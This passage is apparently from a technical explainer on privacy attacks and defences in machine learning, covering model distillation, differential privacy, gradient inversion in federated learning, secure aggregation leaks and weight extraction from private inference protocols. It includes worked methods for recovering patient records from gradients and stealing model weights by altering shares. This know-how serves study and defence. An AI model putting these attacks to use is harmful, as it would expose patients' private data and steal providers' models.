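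Users can get around a limit by opening more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, no more than an enthusiastic customer might send in a few months. Several clinics could also pool their answers while each stayed within its limit.

Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how often a user may adjust token scores for the same prompt. To enforce this, the provider would have to store every user's prompts and compare them across all accounts to catch people who use several. The researchers warn that storing these prompts together would itself be a serious privacy risk.

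Providers have instead concentrated on detecting copiers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90–99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that the figure refers to the reasoning text copiers extract. The quality of the copiers' models may not have fallen by as much.

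According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the detection software has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but customers may have to pay for the legitimate requests it blocks. At 0.1%, a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day would block 10,000 of them.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy, which bounds how much one record can change the probability of any output, gives a direct limit on membership inference, though not on model extraction. Let *S* be all the outputs that would make the attacker guess "member". The probability of *S* is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data, and the false-positive rate if it was not. The definition therefore gives

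true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 2.7% for ε = 1 and about 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 8, the formula gives a bound far above 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker.

The limit holds for every record and every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An experiment such as Banaei and colleagues' measures only how well one attack did on average. Their 3.8% would be compatible with an ε of about 1.3, but their model had no such guarantee, and an unusual document might have been much easier to identify.

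The company can add the noise during training or to each answer. If it adds enough noise during training, the guarantee covers any number of queries, because every answer depends on the records only through the finished model. Adding noise to the answers doesn't change the model, but the privacy loss adds up with each query, as it did for the hospital's repeated counts.

Both approaches protect individual records, so a patient who contributed eight scans would have a weaker guarantee, with eight times the ε. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that steps outside the model, such as removing duplicates from the training data or filtering the model's output, can leak information even if the model itself has a proven guarantee.

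### Catching copiers when queries are encrypted

A provider usually has to read the queries to detect model extraction, but private prediction is designed to prevent this. Stronger protection for the clinic's scans therefore makes it harder for the company to tell whether the clinic is copying its model.

Even when queries are encrypted, the provider can see who sends them, when and how many. The NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory recommends watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. It also recommends looking for suspicious prompts, which the provider can't do if the prompts are encrypted. Traffic figures would reveal a campaign of 151 million exchanges, but not a clinic that sends 31 made-up patient records to a linear model.

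Requiring users to prove that their inputs are valid would not help much. DAP's clients already prove that an encrypted measurement lies in the permitted range, and a clinic could do the same for a scan. But the inputs for the three patients that revealed the nodule model were all within any reasonable range, so they would have passed the check.

A more promising approach is to make detection part of the protected computation. The ideal functionality would run a detection program on the query and warn the provider if the query looked suspicious. The warning would be permitted leakage, and what it revealed would depend on the program. If the program flagged large tumours, the provider would learn which patients had them. The clinic would therefore want to inspect the program, but anyone who could inspect it could also work out how to evade it.

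The program would also need to store earlier queries, because a single one rarely looks suspicious. Two servers that hold secret shares of all queries could compare the queries across accounts without reading them. Homomorphic encryption makes this much harder, because each customer normally has a separate key and the provider can't combine ciphertexts from different customers. In an enclave, the program could read the unencrypted queries at nearly full speed, but the clinic's privacy would depend on the security of the hardware.

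Slow cryptographic protocols offer some protection for now against users who try to copy a model from its answers. PUMA takes five minutes per token, so nobody could use it to collect millions of answers. This protection will shrink as the protocols improve, and confidential GPUs hardly slow copying because their overhead is below 7%.

The US agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. In private prediction, the parties would have to include this in the agreed function, because a provider that altered answers unannounced would no longer be following the protocol. The clinic would then have to accept that some diagnoses might be deliberately altered. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of every 10,000 patients would receive an altered diagnosis.

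## What institutions learn when they share models or train together

A hospital that trains a model with other hospitals usually receives the model itself, while an API user sees only the model's answers. The hospital may also receive messages during training that API users don't see. What it can learn about the other hospitals' patients depends on what the hospitals exchange.

### Three ways to work together

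Hospitals can train separately and exchange the finished weights, then average them or use the models side by side. In federated learning, they train one model together over many rounds, and in each round a coordinator combines their updates into the next version. In joint prediction, every hospital keeps its model secret, and a protocol combines the models' answers to each query.

| Arrangement | What each hospital receives | What the coordinator or servers receive |
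|---|---|---|
| Exchanging finished weights | Every other hospital's complete model | Nothing, if the hospitals send the weights directly |
| Federated learning | The combined model after every round | Every hospital's update in every round, unless masks or encryption hide it |
| Joint prediction | Nothing from the other hospitals | Shares of the models and queries, and in some designs the answers |

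Federated learning doesn't need a coordinator. In *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) describe how a central server concentrates trust, and how machines can instead combine their updates among themselves using a method called AllReduce. In a common version, each machine passes a partial sum to the next. Without masks, however, the second hospital in the chain receives numbers computed from the first hospital's data alone.

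### What the finished model gives each hospital

A hospital with its own copy of the weights can query the model as often as it likes, at no charge and without anyone watching. It sees exact probabilities and every value inside the network, so rounding the outputs, limiting queries and detecting copying offer no protection. In federated learning, it also has the model from every round and can compare versions to see how the other hospitals' records changed the model.

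Membership inference becomes more revealing too. A hospital knows its own patients, so if an attack correctly shows that somebody else's record was in the training data, that record came from one of the other hospitals, or from the only other hospital if just two trained together.

In a Swedish project, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator, concluded in 2023 that the two would disclose personal data to each other when they combined their training results. Either could obtain some of the other's data with membership inference or a related attack, although IMY called this cumbersome. Swedish law generally treats patient data as secret, even between public authorities. IMY did not extend its conclusion to every form of federated learning.

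Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the project ended because of this review. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to the technique, provided each project assesses its own risks.

The hospitals don't have to receive the model. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Training in IoT Aggregation Scenarios* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes Heda, a system in which only the party that wants the model learns its weights. With *n* data owners, Heda tolerates collusion among up to *n* − 1 of them, but only up to *n* − 2 if they collude with the recipient of the model. In the running example, a third hospital's records would be safe if the company colluded with one hospital, but not if it colluded with two. Heda trains only simple models, such as logistic regression.

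### How one update reveals a record

In federated learning, the coordinator can learn much more from a single hospital's update than from the finished model. An update usually contains a gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly.

Take the nodule model from the previous section, with weights of 0.2 for diameter and 0.05 for age and a bias of −4. Its score is

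*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

Let *L* be the training error and *g* the rate at which *L* changes with *z*. If *w*₁ increases by a small amount, *z* increases by *x*₁ times that amount, so the gradient for *w*₁ is *g* · *x*₁. Likewise, the gradient for *w*₂ is *g* · *x*₂, and the gradient for the bias is *g*. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient cancels *g* and leaves *x*₁ and *x*₂, the patient's record.

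Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 60, with a 12 mm nodule and a confirmed diagnosis, which the hospital codes as 1. The score is 2.4 + 3 − 4 = 1.4. With the error *L* = (*z* − 1)²/2, *g* is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The hospital sends the gradients 4.8, 24 and 0.4, and the coordinator computes 4.8/0.4 = 12 and 24/0.4 = 60. Since the coordinator knows the current weights, it can compute the score of 1.4, subtract 0.4 and recover the diagnosis. Sending new weights instead of gradients doesn't help the hospital, because the coordinator can subtract the old weights, and the size of the training step cancels in the division.

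The same division works for any neuron in a fully connected first layer, where every neuron receives the whole input, as long as the neuron responds to the record. At a later layer, the division returns only the values that entered that layer.

Hospitals normally compute each gradient from a batch of records. If the batch also contains a second patient with the same diagnosis, aged 44 with a 20 mm nodule, that patient's score is 2.2 and *g* is 1.2. The averaged gradients are then 14.4, 38.4 and 0.8, and dividing the first two by the third gives a diameter of 18 mm and an age of 48. These values match neither patient because they are a weighted average of both records, with weights of one quarter for the first and three quarters for the second, in proportion to their *g* values of 0.4 and 1.2.

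The coordinator gets many different mixtures from a larger network. A record adds nothing to the gradient of a ReLU neuron whose output for that record is zero, so each neuron may mix a different subset of the batch. If a neuron responds to only one record, the division returns that record exactly. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that honest-but-curious analytical attacks have worked on batches of up to 200 records. These attacks need the batch to have fewer records than each record has numbers. Images easily meet this condition, but a hospital that trains on 30 measurements per patient would be safe from these attacks with batches of 30 or more.

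The coordinator also has to know which of its reconstructions are real. It can recognise a plausible lung scan by eye, but it can't tell from a reconstructed record such as "18 mm, age 48" that the two numbers belong to different people. Diana and colleagues solve this by letting the coordinator choose the model's weights so that it can isolate single records and check that it has done so. Choosing the weights this way goes beyond honest-but-curious behaviour.

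### Reconstruction from realistic models

For image networks, most attackers search for the input instead of solving for it. The coordinator starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares that with the gradient the hospital sent. It then changes the image slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times.

Early studies recovered recognisable photographs this way. But Valadi and colleagues found that the attack mostly fails on modern networks, even though they gave the attacker several advantages, including known labels and, in most tests, a batch of one image.

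| Model | Images | Batch size | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, normalisation before each convolution | 32 × 32 pixels | 16 | Recognisable content |
| ResNet18, normalisation after each convolution | 32 × 32 pixels | 16 | Nothing meaningful |
| Swin-T | 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | 224 × 224 pixels | 2 | Almost only noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Weak traces of colour |
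| MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 224 × 224 pixels | 1 | Almost only noise |
| Three object detectors | Photographs of everyday scenes | 1 | Noise or weak colour |

The two ResNet18 models are the same size and differ only in the order of operations within each block, so a hospital can't judge its risk from the network's size.

Valadi and colleagues also strengthened the attack by using more of the information the coordinator sees. Some networks keep running averages of their internal values, and a hospital may send these along with the weights. With the usual setting, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's. If the coordinator sent out an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's average was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. The attacker can then look for images that produce this value. Reconstructions improved for the vulnerable ResNet18 but stayed meaningless for the other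 one.

Most of these researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but they state the limits of their results. They tested one image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generator, a second network already trained on typical images. Most importantly for the three hospitals, they warn that medical systems often use small networks and low-resolution images. These resemble the settings where the attack worked, so their conclusions don't cover a typical diagnostic model.

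In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues tested an attacker with a generator against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning in which each hospital trains and sends only small additional matrices. These smaller updates carry less information, and ordinary attacks often recovered the patches of an image in the wrong order. Badiya and colleagues therefore gave each layer trainable numbers that encode where each patch belongs, and the attacker used the gradients of these numbers to arrange the patches. With one image per update, this change cut the squared error of the reconstructions by a factor of roughly 10 for small everyday images, 6 for faces and 15 for cars.

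They describe the coordinator as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture before training starts and then follows the protocol. This is a generous reading of the term, but it shows a gap in the assumption. The company in the running example writes the training program, so it could choose an architecture that leaks more without breaking any rule. The extra numbers also improve the model's performance, so the company has an innocent reason to include them.

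*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work that extends these attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to language models, whose gradients can expose private text. A coordinator can keep every update it receives and try again when better attacks appear, so an attack that fails today is weak evidence that the records are safe.

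### Adding up masked updates

The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. Bonawitz and colleagues published the standard secure aggregation protocol in 2017. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks cancel when the coordinator adds up the uploads.

Suppose the hospitals' updates for one weight are 12, 30 and 25, and arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 400, hospitals 1 and 3 share 250, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 700.

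| Hospital | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 400 + 250 | 662 |
| 2 | 30 | − 400 + 700 | 330 |
| 3 | 25 | − 250 − 700 | 75 |
| Sum | 67 | 0 | 67 |

The uploads add up to 1,067, which wraps around to 67. A simulator given only this sum can draw two uploads at random and choose the third to make the total match, so the coordinator learns nothing beyond the sum. In practice, each pair exchanges a short random seed and expands it into one mask per weight. The guarantee then holds only if nobody can distinguish the expanded masks from random numbers.

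The masks no longer cancel if hospital 3 loses its connection before it uploads. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its seeds into secret shares and distributes them to the others, who can then help the coordinator rebuild hospital 3's masks, 250 and 700, and remove them from the sum. But if hospital 3 was only slow and its upload of 75 arrives later, the coordinator can add back 950 and read the update, 25, even though everybody followed the protocol.

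Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each hospital add a second, private mask that is not paired with any other hospital's. If hospital 3's private mask is 90, its upload is 165, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 115, which still includes the private mask. The hospitals hold shares of this mask as well. They help the coordinator remove the private masks of hospitals that finished the round and the pairwise masks of those that dropped out, but never both kinds for the same hospital.

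*LightSecAgg* (2021) gives the condition for this protocol as *N* − *D* > *T*, where *N* is the number of participants, *D* the number that may drop out and *T* the number that may collude. The work of rebuilding masks can grow with the square of *N*, which matters for thousands of phones but not for three hospitals. *FederBoost* (2020) assumes that its participants are large organisations that stay connected, which makes the protocol much simpler.

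Three hospitals satisfy the condition with one dropout and one colluder, but updates can still leak. If hospital 3 drops out, the sum covers only hospitals 1 and 2, and either can subtract its own update to get the other's.

### When the sum gives away an update

Hospitals 1 and 2 can do the same to hospital 3 in a complete round. They contributed 12 + 30 = 42, so hospital 3 contributed 67 − 42 = 25. They don't need the coordinator's help, because every hospital receives the new model and can work out the sum from it. Any *n* − 1 of *n* institutions can recover the remaining one's update, whichever encryption or masking they use, because the sum is a permitted output.

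Secure aggregation does not protect two institutions from each other. It would have hidden the two Swedish hospitals' updates from a coordinator, but each hospital could have subtracted its own update from the total to recover the other's, and then attacked that. With three hospitals, each one acting alone can recover only the sum of the other two's updates.

A sum of gradients is the gradient of a larger batch. If three hospitals each train on 32 scans, the coordinator receives the same total as it would from a single hospital with 96. The larger batch makes reconstruction harder, but analytical attacks have worked with batches this large on suitable networks. Secure aggregation mainly hides which hospital a reconstructed scan came from.

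*PrivColl* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) includes the subtraction problem in its threat model. In this setting, the institutions hold different facts about the same patients, for example scans at one hospital and blood tests at another. If all but one of them colluded with the node that adds up their results, they could recover the last one's contribution, so the design requires at least two institutions to remain honest.

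PrivColl is fast because the parties never multiply encrypted or secret-shared numbers. Zhang and colleagues report that training a small network on images of handwritten digits took 22.5 minutes, compared with more than 81 hours for SecureML. But in PrivColl's proof, the corrupted parties also get a table of similarities between patients. Each entry is the sum of the products of two patients' corresponding features at the honest institutions. If the features are yes-or-no diagnoses, a patient's entry with themselves is the number of diagnoses they have. If two patients have three diagnoses each and their joint entry is also 3, their records are identical, so anyone who knows one record knows the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that many different data sets would fit the same table, which makes full reconstruction unlikely but doesn't prevent such inferences.

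Changing the group of participants creates another leak. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) shows that an honest-but-curious server can compare sums from several rounds to isolate individual models, even if every round is secure on its own. Suppose only two of the three hospitals take part each time:

| Round | Participants | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 55 |

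Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 24, which is twice hospital 1's value of 12. The other two values follow by subtraction. The recovered values are exact only if each hospital contributes the same number in every round. Real contributions vary, but a hospital's local model often changes very little late in training.

The remedy is to keep participants in fixed groups that always take part together, so that no combination of sums can isolate one member. The coordinator can then learn nothing more detailed than the sum for one group. In a federation of three hospitals, all three would have to take part in every round, whereas a federation of 30 could form ten groups of three.

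### Encrypted training with a noisy release

Secure aggregation reveals the combined model after every round. In October 2026, *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* proposed keeping the model encrypted throughout training. Its threshold decryption requires every client to supply its share of the secret key. The clients compute their own updates on an encrypted model and never see the results.

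Nobody can tell from the encrypted model whether training is working, so the server copies the model and adds random noise to the copy, which the clients then decrypt together. Training continues from the original, so the noise never builds up in the model. The final model that the clients receive also has noise added, and they can query it without limit.

The study compares this with the simpler method in which each client adds noise to its own unencrypted update. It considers two cases of collusion, one in which all clients but one pool their information and another in which the server joins them.

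Suppose *k* clients take part in each round, all with equally many records, and each would add noise with variance σ² under the simpler method. The colluders can subtract everything they contributed, which leaves the honest client's update with noise of variance σ². In the encrypted design, the server gives the average noise of variance σ²/*k*. One client's update makes up only 1/*k* of the average, so to isolate it the colluders must multiply by *k*, which multiplies the variance by *k*². The noise that protects the honest client then has variance

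*k*² · σ²/*k* = *k*σ².

If the server joins the colluders, they can subtract its noise. The study therefore has each of the *n* clients add an encrypted portion of the noise, with variance σ²/(*kn*). The colluders know every portion except the honest client's, which leaves noise with variance *k*² · σ²/(*kn*) = *k*σ²/*n*.

| Colluders | Noise in each update, no encryption | Encrypted, 5 of 100 clients per round | Encrypted, 3 of 3 hospitals per round |
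|---|---|---|---|
| All other clients | σ² | 5σ² | 3σ² |
| All other clients and the server | σ² | 0.05σ² | σ² |

With 100 clients, a colluding server reduces the protective noise by a factor of 100. Each client could add enough noise to protect itself alone, but the released model would then contain 100 times the intended noise variance. Three hospitals that all take part in every round lose much less protection to a colluding server.

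If the server colludes, which design is better depends on how many noisy results the colluders see, as well as on the variances. A client in the study takes part in about 25 of the 500 rounds, so without encryption the colluders see about 25 noisy updates from it, whereas the encrypted design can release a single model at the end. The study analyses this case but doesn't measure it.

Its measurements assume that the server does not collude. The 100 clients, each a person with their own handwriting samples, trained a small image network. The researchers estimated ε, the privacy loss, by running membership attacks. The test loss measures the model's errors, so lower is better in both columns.

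| Noise setting σ | Design | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise in each update, no encryption | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted, noisy copy released every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted, noisy final model only | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise in each update, no encryption | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted, noisy final model only | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Encrypted training was more accurate and leaked less at both noise settings, and the difference in accuracy was larger with more noise. The clients also gain privacy if they inspect the model less often. But the ε values are estimates from particular attacks, and a stronger attack could reveal more. Even an ε of 4.32 would allow one client's data to make some outcomes about 75 times as likely.

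The researchers also trained these models without encryption, because the estimates needed 4,000 training runs. In a separate simulation, the errors that encryption introduces had almost no effect on the final model. Speed is a more serious obstacle. An earlier system they cite needed up to a week to train one small network under encryption. The three hospitals would also have to rely on each other to stay, because if one left with its share of the key, the other two could not decrypt the model.

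### Joint prediction with PRICURE

*PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) avoids sharing a model altogether. Each hospital trains a model on its own records, secret-shares it between two servers, called workers, and can then go offline. A clinic secret-shares its scan between the same workers, which compute shares of every model's answer and send them to an aggregator. The aggregator reconstructs each model's answer from its shares, combines the answers by a vote, adds noise and sends the clinic the winning diagnosis.

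| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Each hospital | Only its own model |
| Each worker | One share of every model, of the scan and of every answer |
| The aggregator | Every model's answer in readable form, and the true result of the vote |
| The clinic | The diagnosis that wins after the aggregator adds noise |

The workers must not collude, since together they could read the scan and all the models. The paper's formulas have each worker multiply only its own shares, which would give wrong answers, such as 100 instead of 35 for the pixel 7 and the weight 5 from the earlier example. However, the software builds on existing protocols that multiply shares correctly.

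The noise limits what the clinic can learn about the hospitals' patients. Jarin and Eshete tested a membership attack with equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing would be right half the time. On a model that predicts how long intensive care patients stay in hospital, the attack was right 61.2% of the time without noise and 52.1% with noise at ε = 0.1. On images of clothing, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 51.2%. But an ε of 0.1 applies to only one answer, and 100 answers about the same records could bring the total ε to 10.

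The loss of accuracy is harder to judge. With 50 model owners, PRICURE recognised 92.6% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.05, but only 55.5% at ε = 0.03. The paper gives the accuracy without privacy protection as 92.4% in one place and 96.6% in another, so the loss at ε = 0.05 is either nothing or four percentage points. On the clothing images, accuracy with 40 owners was 82.8% both with noise at ε = 0.1 and without noise. Dividing the data among more owners also lowered accuracy, because each model had fewer examples to learn from. For breast cancer images, the best accuracy was 73.4% with 10 owners and 71.6% with 100.

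The figure of 92.6% looks too high for an ε of 0.05. Changing one patient's record could change one model's vote, so the usual formula gives noise with a scale of 1/ε, or 20 votes, on the count for each digit. Even if all 50 models voted for the correct digit, this much noise would make one of the nine wrong digits win about 38% of the time. The experiment therefore probably used less noise than this ε requires, which would make its real privacy guarantee weaker.

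PRICURE is also slow. With 50 models, one prediction took nearly 13 minutes on a rented machine with two processors, compared with 0.025 seconds without protection. With one model, a protected prediction took 1.5 seconds. The time grows with the number of hospitals because the workers have to run every model on every scan.

The aggregator is the weakest point for privacy. Jarin and Eshete treat the workers and the clinic as curious, but they assume that the aggregator won't reveal the true results or use them to attack the models. The aggregator sees each hospital's answer separately and before noise is added, which is much more than the clinic sees. If an administrator at the aggregator opened a client account, they could submit scans of their choice and use the exact answers to copy every hospital's model.

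The workers could remove most of this risk by counting the votes and adding the noise while everything is still secret-shared, then sending their shares of the result directly to the clinic. Finding the winning diagnosis this way requires comparisons that would make each prediction even slower, but nobody would see the individual answers unless the workers colluded.

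## What changes when a party departs from the protocol

A proof against honest-but-curious parties applies only to parties that run the program the protocol prescribes. According to University of Illinois lecture notes, the designer then has to consider "a single, known piece of adversarial code", whereas malicious security is harder because it has to cover every program that runs in a reasonable time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems for private prediction with transformers. Of these, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties, four allow for malicious ones and three leave the matter unclear.

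The risk depends on what a party can gain from a small deviation from the protocol. The clinic, the cloud provider and the coordinator can each gain a great deal by changing a few numbers, often without anyone noticing.

### A clinic that changes its shares

In Delphi and similar two-party systems, the clinic and the company's server hold shares of the values that pass between the network's layers. After each linear layer, a garbled circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU and returns fresh shares. The clinic enters its own share each time, and the protocol does not check that this is the share the clinic holds.

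*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) uses this gap in a model extraction attack. In a toy network with one hidden neuron, the neuron computes 2*x* − 9 and applies ReLU, and the last layer multiplies the result by 3. Arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 993 stands for −7. If the clinic enters *x* = 1, the neuron computes −7, ReLU turns it into 0, and the answer is 0. An honest-but-curious clinic learns very little from this.

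Suppose the clinic's share of −7 is 393 and the server's is 600. A malicious clinic adds 100 to its share and enters 493. The circuit computes 93, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and splits it into, say, 20 for the clinic and 73 for the server. The clinic then subtracts 100 from its new share, which turns 20 into 920. The shares add up to 993, or −7, so the last layer returns −21, as it would if the network had no ReLU.

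The clinic can also choose what enters the last layer. If it subtracts 100 before the ReLU, the result is 0. If it then adds 1 to its new share, the answer is 3, which is the secret weight. Dividing −21 by 3 gives the neuron's value, −7. Repeating this with *x* = 2 gives −5, and from the two values the clinic can work out the formula 2*x* − 9. In a larger network, it can set all neurons but one to zero and recover the weights piece by piece.

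The server does not notice a shifted share, because it looks as random as a correct one. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's answers. According to the slides for their talk, *MUSE* (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues), the attack recovers the exact weights, and the number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the network's depth. They tested it on networks 100 times as deep as the earlier attack had handled, with 60 times as many weights.

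### Tags that reveal a changed share

To stop the attack, Muse attaches a secret tag to each value. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 101 and the server picks a secret key, 37. The tag for the value 12 is 37 × 12, which is 40 after wrapping around. If the clinic shifts the value to 17, the correct tag becomes 23. The clinic would have to add 84 to the tag, but it can't work out that number without the key, and a guess succeeds about once in 100 attempts. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the chance of a lucky guess is negligible.

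Once the preparation is complete, a prediction with Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as with the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. The preparation has a much larger overhead. The slides by Srinivasan and colleagues show about 20 times the communication of Delphi, and *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) reports that Muse's computation and communication are about 15 times Delphi's.

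Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC*, set out to provide the same protection at semi-honest cost. By Fang and colleagues' account, SIMC computes at least four times as efficiently as Muse and exchanges 28 times less data. CRISP improves on this again. For a seven-layer image network on an Apple M1 Pro processor, Fang and colleagues measured the following:

| System | Preparation | Prediction | Data exchanged in total |
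|---|---|---|---|
| SIMC | 32.8 s | 34.5 s | 6.3 GB |
| CRISP | 16.4 s | 22.4 s | 0.2 GB |

They did not run a semi-honest system for comparison, so these figures don't show how much the protection itself still costs.

Fang and colleagues also describe a possible leak in SIMC. If developers combine the protocol with garbled circuits that they reuse for several inputs, the clinic may be able to read each ReLU's inputs and outputs. It could then find the weights between two layers by linear regression. In a test on one layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights was below 0.0001. The leak depends on this reuse, but reusing circuits saves work in other protocols, so a developer could easily introduce the leak by accident.

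### A cloud provider that returns the weights

Encrypted prediction can protect the company's weights from the cloud provider if decryption requires two keys. In the design that *SONNI* examines, the clinic encrypts its scan under one key and the company encrypts its weights under another. The provider combines them into an encrypted answer. The company removes its part of the encryption without learning anything, and the clinic removes the rest and reads the answer.

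An honest-but-curious provider and clinic can't read the weights even if they pool their views, because they don't have the company's key. A malicious provider can send back the encrypted weights in place of the answer. The company applies its key as usual, and the clinic decrypts the weights. The company can't detect the switch, because the clinic's encryption still hides the contents. With 1,024 numbers per ciphertext, 32 false answers reveal a model with 32,768 weights. An administrator at the provider who had opened a clinic account could do this alone.

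The company can't inspect each answer before releasing it, since that would reveal the diagnosis. *SONNI* instead hides test values among the clinic's data:

1. The company adds secret test inputs to the encrypted scan and shuffles them among the pixels. It also adds a random test function of the same form as the model, and shuffles the weights to match.
2. The provider computes all the results without knowing which positions are tests.
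3. The company multiplies the results by random masks and helps the clinic decrypt the masked results.
4. The clinic returns a hash, a short fingerprint, of the masked test results. If this matches the company's own calculation, the company reveals the masks and the clinic can read its answer.

With *d* ordinary positions and *m* tests, the paper shows that the chance of stealing *k* weights unnoticed is at most (*d*/(*d* + *m*))^*k*, apart from negligible terms. With 32 tests among 1,024 positions, a provider would have about a 72% chance of stealing ten weights unnoticed, but only about a 1% chance for 128 weights. Two tests would make it practically impossible to steal all 32,768 weights unnoticed, but a provider that took one weight at a time could collect about 350 before it had an even chance of getting caught. With 32 tests, a provider would have a 91% chance of stealing all three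 parameters of the simple nodule model unnoticed.

The paper acknowledges that the shuffling rules out rotations, which move numbers within a ciphertext. Many efficient methods for multiplying matrices need rotations. The paper also acknowledges that a failed test doesn't show who cheated, so a dishonest clinic could get an honest provider blacklisted.

The security argument has two further gaps. Encrypted arithmetic is slightly inexact, so both sides round the test results before hashing them, and the provider can hide a weight in the digits that rounding removes. If both sides round to two decimal places, for example, the provider can add a thousandth of a weight of 0.2 to one result. There is a 3% chance that this result is a test, and even then the added amount rarely changes the rounded value, so the chance of detection is below 0.1%. If the clinic submits the same scan twice and the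 provider alters only the second answer, the clinic might read 0.8310 and 0.8312. It can then multiply the difference by 1,000 to recover the weight of 0.2.

The other gap affects the clinic's privacy. A dishonest company could claim that the position of the real answer is a test position and receive a hash of the masked answer. Because the company knows the mask, it can mask and hash every possible answer and look for a match. A probability rounded to two decimal places has only 101 possible values. *SONNI* argues that the company would have to break the hash function to learn anything, but this search reveals the answer without breaking it.

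### A coordinator that rewrites the model

In federated learning, a hospital's update mixes records together, and an honest-but-curious coordinator may fail to separate them. Diana and colleagues' attack makes the separation easy by having the coordinator choose the model's weights. A simple version needs a fully connected first layer in which every neuron measures the same quantity but has a different threshold.

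Take the two patients whose gradients gave a meaningless average of 18 mm and 48 years. One was 60 years old with a 12 mm nodule, and the other was 44 with a 20 mm nodule. Suppose one neuron responds to patients over 40, another responds only to those over 50, and the later layers treat both neurons alike. With the same error signals as before, 0.4 and 1.2, the hospital sends these averaged gradients:

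| Neuron | Diameter | Age | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to patients over 40 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Responds to patients over 50 | 2.4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 12 | 26.4 | 0.6 |

The coordinator recovers both records exactly. Dividing the second row by its bias gradient gives 12 mm and 60 years, and dividing the third row by 0.6 gives 20 mm and 44 years.

For scans, the neurons could measure average brightness. If 1,000 thresholds divide typical scans into equally likely bands, a scan in a batch of 32 has a 97% chance (0.999³¹) of being alone in its band. Secure aggregation hardly helps, because the chance is still 91% in a sum over the three hospitals' 96 scans. Both figures assume that each hospital sends a plain gradient and that the error signal reaches every neuron. By comparison, the attacks that Valadi and colleagues tested, which left the model unaltered, mostly failed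 on modern networks.

A coordinator can also send different models to different hospitals. If it gives hospitals 1 and 2 a model whose first-layer neurons never activate, those hospitals' gradients for that layer are zero. The summed gradient for the layer is then hospital 3's alone, even though the masks work as designed.

The hospitals can detect much of this with little effort. They can compare hashes of the models they received to check that they all got the same one. To detect altered weights, they can share their masked uploads with one another. In the earlier example the uploads were 662, 330 and 75, from which the hospitals can learn only the sum, 67. Each hospital can add them up and check that the coordinator changed the model by the right amount. They also need to agree on the starting weights, for example by generating them from a public random number. These checks don't detect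 a harmful architecture in the company's training program, so somebody at the hospitals still has to read the code.

### What a malicious party may do anyway

Malicious security still allows some dishonest behavior. Its definition lets the simulator replace the corrupted party's input before sending it to the trusted party, because no protocol can force people to tell the truth about their data. A hospital can still train on false diagnoses, and a clinic can still probe the model with made-up scans. Many protocols also let a malicious party stop the run after it receives its own result and before the others get theirs.

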